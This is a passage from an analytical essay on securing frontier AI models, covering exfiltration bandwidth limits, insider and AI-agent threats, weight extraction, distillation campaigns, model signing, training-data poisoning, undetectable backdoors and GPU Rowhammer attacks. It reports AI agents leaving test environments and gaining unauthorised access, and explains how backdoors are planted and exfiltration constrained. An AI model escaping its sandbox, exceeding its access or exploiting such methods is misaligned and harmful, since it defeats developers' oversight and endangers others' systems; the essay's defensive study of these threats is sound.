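| All the weights, at 16 bits each | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 51 years |
| The same weights at 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 46 days | 13 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit weights | 125 gigabytes | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| One user's conversations for a year, as text | 50 megabytes | 7 minutes | 11 hours |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 megabytes | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |
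| An AES-256 key | 32 bytes | Under a millisecond | 26 milliseconds |

These reductions work better on some models than on others. Kimi K3's published file already uses only about four and a half bits per weight, so using fewer bits would save little more space. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. On that assumption, a defender would have less than three weeks to notice a theft under the limit of one megabit a second, but five years under a limit of 10 kilobits a second. After five years, the model would probably have lost most of its commercial value.

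The limit works only if the model is much larger than everything it legitimately has to send out. A token of text takes up roughly four bytes, so a 10-kilobit line carries about 300 tokens a second, enough for six conversations at 50 tokens a second each. A commercial service with 100,000 simultaneous conversations at the same speed sends out 20 megabytes a second, which adds up to the size of a two-terabyte model in about 28 hours. Any limit loose enough for that service would be nearly useless against theft, unless other controls could distinguish weights from answers.

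Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose ways to send less data out of the enclave. It can discard the long reasoning a model writes before its answer, or combine many results into a summary. The strongest model might send out only a plan for an experiment, for a weaker model outside the enclave to carry out. This would greatly reduce outgoing data, but researchers who cannot see a model's reasoning may find its mistakes harder to understand.

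Individual quotas also have to fit within the overall limit. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year, or about 16 gigabytes for Kimi K3. As an example, it also suggests allowing up to 50 approved researchers a gigabyte a month each. If all 50 used their full allowance, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, more than a third of the model. It's unlikely that all 50 would be dishonest, but an intruder might take over many of their accounts, so the connection also needs a limit on total output.

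The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and not much of a burden on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind. The arithmetic supports a limit for a closed research enclave, but the sceptics have a strong case when it comes to a public service.

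### Keys and training insights

A limit on outgoing data offers almost no protection for small secrets. Even a slow connection can transmit an AES key in a fraction of a second, so the key belongs in a hardware security module.

Training insights are harder to protect than keys, because researchers have to understand them to use them. The insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better methods. A rival who stole a year's worth of these improvements could in principle get the same results with about a third of the chips.

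The researchers list 44 ways to obtain these insights. Participants in the study rated methods that work through people as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. Some leaks involve no spy, because an employee can reveal too much in a conference talk or over a drink. Hackers can also get insights without reaching the weights. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

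Employees can also take what they know to a competitor without stealing any files. Many leading American AI companies are in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a rival. A company can sue a former employee who discloses a trade secret, but it is difficult to prove that he used a method he remembered rather than one he thought of later.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, in which each team learns only the part it needs and very few people know how everything fits together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for insights, to match the five for weights. The lowest two mostly require ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme for detecting insiders. The highest two would require companies to use isolated offices shielded against radio leaks and to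 restrict researchers' travel and communication.

A company may reasonably choose different levels of protection for its weights and its insights. Weights can stay on a few machines, so protecting them mainly affects the people who use those machines. Protecting insights to the same standard restricts ordinary conversation between colleagues, which is also how many new insights arise. For most companies, the highest levels of insight protection would therefore probably do more harm than good, unless they expect a particular insight to be dangerous in itself.

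### When the insider is a program

The second half of premise 4 concerns trusted programs. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, may hold passwords, edit code and start jobs on the same machines as an engineer. If somebody deceives it with malicious instructions, or it pursues a goal of its own, it can do much of what a bribed engineer could. In one reported case, OpenAI's models left a testing environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*).

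Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out. The company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added software that monitors for escape attempts, blocks them and alerts a person.

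Some controls for human insiders also work on AI agents with little change. An agent can have narrow permissions that expire, and a slow outgoing line limits a model that tries to send out its own weights just as it limits a thief. Other controls work poorly on models. An employer learns little about a model from interviews and references, and two copies of the same model are a poor choice for an approval that needs two independent judgements. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models, which have goals their developers did not intend, as a form of insider threat, but their draft does not yet include measures designed specifically for such models. In her talk, Thiergart said that strong containment could gain time, but that no system could contain a far more capable AI indefinitely.

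### What companies have committed to

Companies do not publish their security levels. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or approaching a solid SL3. She thought some were considerably lower and the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. At that time researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. This was one informed person's impression, and it is now a year and a half old.

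At least one company, Anthropic, has made progress since then. From April 2026 it reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and made its internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. Anthropic said its exposure had been growing faster than its defences, partly because its employees used so many autonomous agents.

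An incident from the same month shows how much can go wrong even when nobody steals a model's weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. Nobody took weights or customer data. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks and the company found out from an outside tip.

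Anthropic formally promises less than it recommends for the industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate AI research, the industry-wide recommendation is roughly RAND's SL4, with controls that bind every insider, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan for such models does not promise SL4. It includes ambitious research on security, and central logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems.

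For today's models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections. When it revised that standard in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders, the people premise 4 is about. It defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition left it unclear whether they include employees of cloud companies, who may be able to reach the machines without having permission to see the weights.

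An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, explains that the company now considers some of these commitments sensible only if other companies match them, because a careful developer could otherwise fall behind and lose its influence over safety. The argument has some force, but every leading company could make it, and if they all did, none would commit first.

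High security slows a company down. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and took some researchers off training work. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous jobs. The disruption was temporary, and many of the improvements belong to RAND's lower security levels.

SL5 would permanently restrict how researchers work. They would have no internet connection, wait for approval before running code on the weights, and share less with colleagues. Thiergart told her audience that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in government programmes would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive, and that few leading engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. A company that accepted these restrictions alone might lose the lead over its competitors that it was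 trying to protect.

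## What can be learned from a model's answers

A developer can keep its weights in an enclave, but if it sells access to the model, it has to send answers out. Encryption protects an answer on its way to the customer, who must decrypt it to read it. Every answer depends on the weights, so it carries a little information about them. Premise 5 is that a customer cannot use this information to rebuild the model, or something close to it.

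People use "stealing a model" to mean different things. In exact extraction, a customer works out some of the model's weights from its answers. In distillation, a customer trains another model on the answers, giving it similar abilities but different weights. In traffic analysis, an eavesdropper learns something about a conversation without reading the answers, from the size and timing of its encrypted messages.

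### What encrypted messages reveal

Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Website encryption hides the content of each piece but not its length. Anyone on the route, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wifi, can therefore record the sizes of the pieces and the delays between them.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether encrypted traffic reveals the topic of a conversation with a model. They sent 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, and up to 11,716 unrelated questions, to each of 28 commercial models, then trained programs to recognise the topic from the encrypted traffic alone. For 17 of the models, they projected that an observer could identify a fifth of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in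 10,000 was on that topic.

The projection extrapolates beyond the data. The test used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, so even a perfect result could not rule out one false alarm in every 4,000 conversations. At that rate, false alarms would outnumber correct identifications by more than ten to one. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about these figures. But their programs improved with more training data, and a real eavesdropper could watch the same person over many conversations.

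An eavesdropper can exploit this leak without breaking a cipher, as with the radio and power leaks from chips. The leak exposes part of the running state but not the weights, and the eavesdropper has to decide in advance which topic to look for.

The researchers notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some others declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add filler text of random length to each piece. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the recognition score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, where 100 is perfect. McDonald and Bar Or thought that was probably enough to make the current attack impractical. Sending several tokens at once worked well for most models they tested, and mixing in fake messages helped somewhat but doubled or tripled the traffic.

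Customers will hardly notice the padding. A provider could hide more by sending each answer in one piece, padded to a standard length, but at 50 tokens a second a customer would wait ten seconds to see the first word of a 500-token answer. That delay seems acceptable for a summary of medical records but irritating in a chat.

### Recovering actual weights

Customers can do more than eavesdroppers because they choose the questions and read the answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this access to recover one layer of models that OpenAI was then selling (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

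Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, whose length is called the model's width. The last layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA-7B, for example, it turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores. The scores cannot all vary independently, because they are combinations of the same 4,096 numbers. Someone with enough complete lists of scores can therefore work out the width and the last layer itself, apart from an unknown mixing of the 4,096 numbers.

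OpenAI's interface showed customers only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but it also let them raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By combining these two features, a customer could work out the rest of the list. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the last layer of a small model called ada for $4 and of a larger one, babbage, for $12. They found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not extract either.

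The last layer holds about 131 million weights in LLaMA-7B, or 2 percent of the total, and only 0.4 percent in the 65-billion-parameter version, so nobody can run a model with that layer alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of the attack. They also saw no obvious way to extend it past one layer, because the steps before that layer are non-linear. Still, nobody had previously obtained precise information about the weights of a deployed model of this kind.

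OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Such changes also hurt honest customers. Developers used the score adjustment, for instance, to keep answers to a fixed format, and adding noise to the probabilities makes them less useful. A milder measure is to forbid customers to adjust scores and get probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

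Some later work tries to learn a model's dimensions from less information. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, calculates a minimum size for a closed model from how well it continues well-known texts. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) tries to infer width, depth and parameter count through interfaces that reveal less than the ones Carlini and colleagues studied. A competitor would like to know these numbers, but they would not give it the model's weights.

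The most ambitious recent result on weights, from November, is *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026). It describes an attack that recovers the working parameters of one complete block, the unit that a language model repeats dozens of times. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the block's design, can feed it any numbers and can see the numbers that come out. A customer of a commercial service can send only text or other ordinary input, and sees only what comes out after the last block. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), a theoretical paper on a related problem, also studies a simplified setting, and its results have no immediate implications for real services.

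The weights are safe because nobody knows how to work backwards from a model's answers through all its layers. The amount of information sent out is not the obstacle, since a large public service can send out as much data as its model contains within a day or two. As with breaking AES, nobody has proved that recovering the weights is impossible, and this problem has had much less scrutiny.

### Training a copy on the answers

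Distillation avoids the problem of working backwards. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model, the "student", to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and they also distill each other's models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, cites Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this.

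A few thousand answers can be enough to improve a particular skill in a model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train an Alibaba model. That model had 72 billion parameters and was already fully trained, so the answers only refined it.

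Companies have reported much larger efforts. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google reported distillation of their models the same month, and Google cited a case with 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security.

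### The September 2026 advisory

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They also accused Moonshot of using data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

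China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry also rejected the accusations, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) complained that the agencies had provided no evidence.

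The advisory names specific companies and models but gives readers little to check its claims against. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used a dozen American models to train its R1 and V3 models. This is hard to believe as written, because the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies also presented no direct evidence of state direction.

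The charge of double standards has some basis. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers who say the companies illegally trained on their work. But even if they did, that would not make it legitimate for others to open thousands of accounts under false identities.

### How much distillation explains

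The larger dispute is about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Sokhansanj doubts that anybody knows how much the accused companies benefited from these exchanges. He notes that DeepSeek had by far the fewest in Anthropic's count, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. This is a fair point against using the number of exchanges to measure the benefit, although Anthropic counted only the traffic it detected on its own service. Measuring the benefit properly would require training the same model with and without the data from American models, and only the accused companies can do that.

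Indirect evidence of how much distillation matters may come soon. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that abilities built on distillation may not last as companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If detection improves and Chinese models keep pace anyway, distillation probably mattered less than the agencies believe. But new chip restrictions could make the result harder to interpret, because they would also slow Chinese developers.

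### Making answers harder to learn from

One defence is to change the answers. Jiang (2026) tested nine versions in *DistillGuard*, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter one as the student. The student trained on 10,000 answers, with no filtering of bad ones. The table gives percentage scores for the strongest version of each defence.

| Change to the answers | Student's maths | Student's coding | Teacher's maths, as customers get it |
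|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | About 72 |
| 30 percent deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | About 60 |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | About 68 |
| Working removed, only the result given | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Removing the working was the only defence that made much difference to the student, and only in maths. The student was already a capable model, so its scores show how little the other defences changed but don't measure how much it had learned from the teacher. Jiang tested only one pair of models, both from the same family, and a determined distiller would also check answers and discard the bad ones.

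The teacher's fall to 12.6 percent is odd, because deleting a model's working after it has finished should not change its result. Perhaps the deletion often removed the result too. Commercial services already use a gentler version of this defence. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that these services let the model reason at length and then hide most of the reasoning, though distillers try to get the model to reveal it. The answer stays just as accurate, but honest customers find it harder to check how the model reached it.

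Per-account rate limits don't help much against a campaign spread across many accounts. By Anthropic's figures, the fraudulent accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary customer could reach in a few months. A limit strict enough to stop the campaign would also have restricted many paying customers.

Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill, and has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. This seems the most promising approach, but it requires honest users to prove who they are and the provider to analyse customers' traffic. Such analysis conflicts with private inference, in which the provider is not supposed to see the prompts. Distillers also adapt. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated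 ones.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. SecureWorld reports that companies are not supposed to tell these customers, since a distiller who knew would switch to another route. This secrecy would make mistakes hard to discover. Suppose a hypothetical service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, who would unknowingly be paying for worse answers. Distillers are presumably a small minority on any large service, so even a good detector would flag many honest customers.

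### Whether a copied ability is a stolen model

Sokhansanj argues that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is not model theft because the distiller never sees inside the original model. He thinks trade-secret law is a poor fit because any customer can get ordinary answers, and that companies have a better case against distillers for using false accounts than for training on the answers.

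Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, yields less than stealing the other model's weights. Even if Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3's weights would not let anyone run Claude Fable 5. Someone who steals the original weights gets all of the model's abilities, including those nobody has asked about, and can study its internals for weaknesses. A distiller gets an imperfect version of the skills they thought to ask for, and also needs a good model to start from and the chips to train it.

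That difference may matter little to a company mainly concerned with its lead over competitors. A rival that can match the model on coding and maths has taken much of its commercial value, even if the rival's weights are different. The difference also matters little for dangerous abilities if distillation transfers them, because the student model need not keep the original's safeguards. Sokhansanj thinks too little is known to say whether distillation does transfer them, and calls for research.

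Premise 5 therefore holds up well for exact weights, at least against known attacks, but poorly for skills that a model displays to anyone who pays. Secrets that never appear in its answers are safer. An imitation of Christiano's digital person, trained on recorded conversations, might reproduce the person's manner and opinions, but not a memory the person had never mentioned or hinted at.

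## Detecting and preventing changes to a model

Unlike distillation, which leaves the original model unchanged, tampering stops a model from doing what its developer built it to do, even though the attacker may learn nothing secret. A developer who notices the change can reload a clean copy, so the main difficulty is detecting it. Premise 6 is that nobody altered the training data, the chips or the code before protection began. Attackers can also change a model later, while it is in a chip's memory or serving customers, and a check that catches one kind of change usually misses the others.

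### Hashes and signatures on weights

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. For a file that contains only the digit 2, the string begins d4735e3a. Changing the 2 to a 3 flips a single bit, and the string then begins 4e074085. Comparing the strings for two copies of a model is therefore enough to check whether the copies are identical.

Comparing a model file's hash with the published hash does not detect tampering if an attacker can replace both the file and the published hash. A signature prevents this, because the attacker would need the developer's private key to sign the new hash.

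A model also includes configuration files and a tokenizer, the table that converts text into tokens. An attacker could make the model read one word as another by swapping two entries in the tokenizer, without changing the weights. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format that Google, NVIDIA and other companies developed together, therefore covers all of these files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developer lists the hash of every file, optionally including datasets, and signs the list once. To save time, the developer can split a very large file into pieces that many processors hash at once.

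The format is already in use. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. IBM signs its Granite models and tells users which identity to check for. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes Google's prototype for Kaggle, a site where people share models. The prototype automatically signs each model during upload under the uploader's identity and records this in a public log. Someone who took over an uploader's account would presumably get a valid signature too, although the log would show when the model was signed.

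The prototype uses Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates so that developers have no long-lived signing key to steal. Sigstore normally signs with a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind of scheme that the undisclosed discoveries of 2026 have cast doubt on, but OMS does not require Sigstore and also accepts other kinds of key.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and checking the signature just before loading the model. If a company signs a model only when publishing it, an insider can alter the weights before then, and the company will sign the altered version.

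A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the key holder signed them, but it does not show that they were sound when signed. The industry group therefore wants developers to sign further claims, such as which data and process produced a model and how it scored on tests. These claims would help auditors trace a fault to a bad dataset, but a developer can sign a false claim, or a true one about data that nobody knew was bad. Users also cannot determine whether a model is sound by reading its weights, which Google (2025) calls "uninspectable".

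### Poisoned training data

Language models learn mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to describe the danger of data poisoning in terms of the share of training data an attacker would have to control, such as 0.1 percent. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1 percent of that is about 155,000 documents. An attacker would need even more documents for larger models, which made the attack look impractical.

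Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly affects whether an attack works. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

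The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model how to respond. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Gibberish is easy to teach and to notice, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a subtler backdoor. The models were also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models go through. They call earlier evidence on this inconclusive, and in a smaller experiment of their own, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The result does show that developers can't rely on the sheer volume of clean data for protection.

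Poisoned documents are easy to plant and hard to find because so few are needed. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model was trained on about 155 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6 percent chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones.

A defender who does collect enough examples is in a much better position. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker whose trigger is a secret rule rather than a fixed phrase. Endlessly many inputs fit the rule, so blocking individual triggers is useless. The attacker wants a rule that, like a digital signature, is easy for him to satisfy and impossible for anyone else to work out. Kaneko proves that the attacker cannot install such a rule if it reaches the model only through the labels on the poisoned examples. A defender with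 the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn any rule the model learned from them.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the theorem. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was simple, and both stayed at chance when recovering the secret amounted to solving a hard lattice problem.

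The theorem assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, which in practice may come only after an incident. It also concerns working out the rule, which is a different task from discovering that a backdoor exists. It doesn't cover an attacker who can set the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who trains the model. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The company can then sell this service to applicants. The paper calls such a backdoor undetectable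 if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

The first of two main results applies to any model but assumes that the bank can only send in applications and read the decisions. The company adds a component that looks for a valid digital signature hidden in the fine detail of the input and changes the decision if it finds one. Real applications almost never contain a valid signature by accident, so the altered model behaves like the original. To find even one application on which the two differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, so the guarantee holds as long as the signature scheme is secure. It does not cover a bank that can read the model's code.

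The second result covers a bank that sees the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used to start training. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only in how it picks those numbers. Distinguishing them from truly random ones requires solving a problem as hard as certain lattice problems. The proof applies to a method called random Fourier features. A similar proof for a simple network with one hidden layer instead assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in noisy data.

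Cryptography helps the attacker here, since he holds the key and the model's owner cannot break the scheme. A mathematical breakthrough that undermined premise 1 might even help the bank, because an efficient way to forge signatures or solve lattice problems could expose the backdoor.

The second result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can fool the lattice-based model more effectively than someone using its backdoor. Small changes to the input fool many ordinary models even without a backdoor, so the key to the lattice-based model gives its holder no real advantage.

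Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The trainer can then use their secret to find, for any input, a very different one that the model treats as almost identical. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find even one such pair in reasonable time.

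The disguise works however much computing power the bank has. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, even a test with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), leaving out smaller factors. Compressing a million numbers into 100 gives a limit of 0.01, so the best possible test would guess correctly at most about 50.5 percent of the time. An honest trainer could use the same secret to prove that a model is his. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models, because their developers train the first layer along with the rest.

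The evidence is weaker for language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which Bogdanov and colleagues call far from practical, and it requires even models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated circuits. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues instead built a cryptographic check into a language model's weights. Nobody can trigger that backdoor without the key, even after reading the weights, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the design is not fully undetectable to someone who can read them. That paper and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extend the idea to modern image classifiers.

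These attacks matter most to users of a model that another organisation trained. For a developer that trains its own models, the threat is an insider or a compromised program with control over the training run. Requiring signed code and approval by two people makes tampering harder, but if those controls fail, testing the finished model may not reveal the tampering.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

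The 2022 paper considers several remedies and finds problems with each. The bank could train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but the signature-based kind can survive this. It could add random noise to every application, which works only if it knows roughly how large the attacker's adjustments are. It could demand a proof that the company ran the training correctly. Producing the proof would take the company considerably more work than the training itself, and the random numbers would have to come from a source the bank trusts. Such a proof is also little help if the bank is paying for the company's expertise in designing the training, because there is no agreed procedure to check against.

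*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes cleaning a model of backdoors without looking for them. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add 27 and 45 reliably, a user can pick a random number, such as 61, and have the program compute 27 + 61, which is 88, and 45 − 61, which is −16 and so becomes 84. The program then adds 88 and 84 to get 172, which becomes 72, the right answer. All three steps are correct about 61 percent of the time (0.85³), so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer is almost always right. An attacker who had corrupted only the sum 27 + 45 would gain nothing, because the program is almost never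 given that sum.

The method requires a task in which the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to random other questions. The paper proves that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. These assumptions are about the task, not the model, so a dishonest trainer can't violate them. But nobody has shown how to break a request to summarise a contract into random requests whose answers combine into the right summary. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

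### Faults in a GPU's memory

A developer can load a correctly signed model and still compute with different weights. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and reading some rows of a chip repeatedly and very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a bit flips. Researchers have exploited this effect, called Rowhammer, on ordinary computer memory for over a decade. Rechecking the hash of the signed file on disk won't detect the change, because only the copy in memory is altered.

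*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation model that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker needed only to run programs as an ordinary user on a GPU shared with the victim, but the card's error correction had to be off. The researchers produced eight flipped bits, and one was enough to lower the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percent. On GPUHammer's website, the team describes a model whose accuracy fell from 80 percent to 0.1 percent.

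Flipping a single bit can do this much damage because of how computers store fractions. A 16-bit number includes an exponent, and flipping the exponent's highest bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. That value then outweighs everything the model adds to it. Damage on this scale is easy to notice. Earlier research on other hardware suggests that well-chosen flips can also plant backdoors, but the GPU experiments have only made models worse at their tasks.

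NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits alongside the data. This kind corrects one flipped bit in a small block and detects two, but it can miss three or "correct" them to the wrong value. Error correction stopped the 2025 attack and several successors, though GPUHammer reports that it slows running models on an A6000 by up to 10 percent.

This protection stopped being enough in 2026, when Lin, Qu and colleagues, in *GPUThor*, produced so many bit flips that some blocks of memory had two or three at once.

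| Attack | Cards tested | Error correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | A6000 | Off | 8 flipped bits, or about 16 per gigabyte of memory tested |
| GPUThor (2026) | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Off | About 72,000 to 377,000 flipped bits per gigabyte |
| GPUThor (2026) | A6000 | On | A crash about once an hour, and control of the whole computer |

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the GPUThor attack succeeded on all four cards with error correction on. The GPUThor paper supports this only for the A6000, because the researchers rented the other three cards from a cloud company that did not let them turn on error correction. They estimated that an A5000 would crash about every 20 minutes.

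Control of the computer is the more serious result because it allows theft as well as tampering. An attacker who has it can copy the weights of any model loaded on an unprotected machine. NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026, according to OSG (2026), a security notice for users of a shared scientific computing network.

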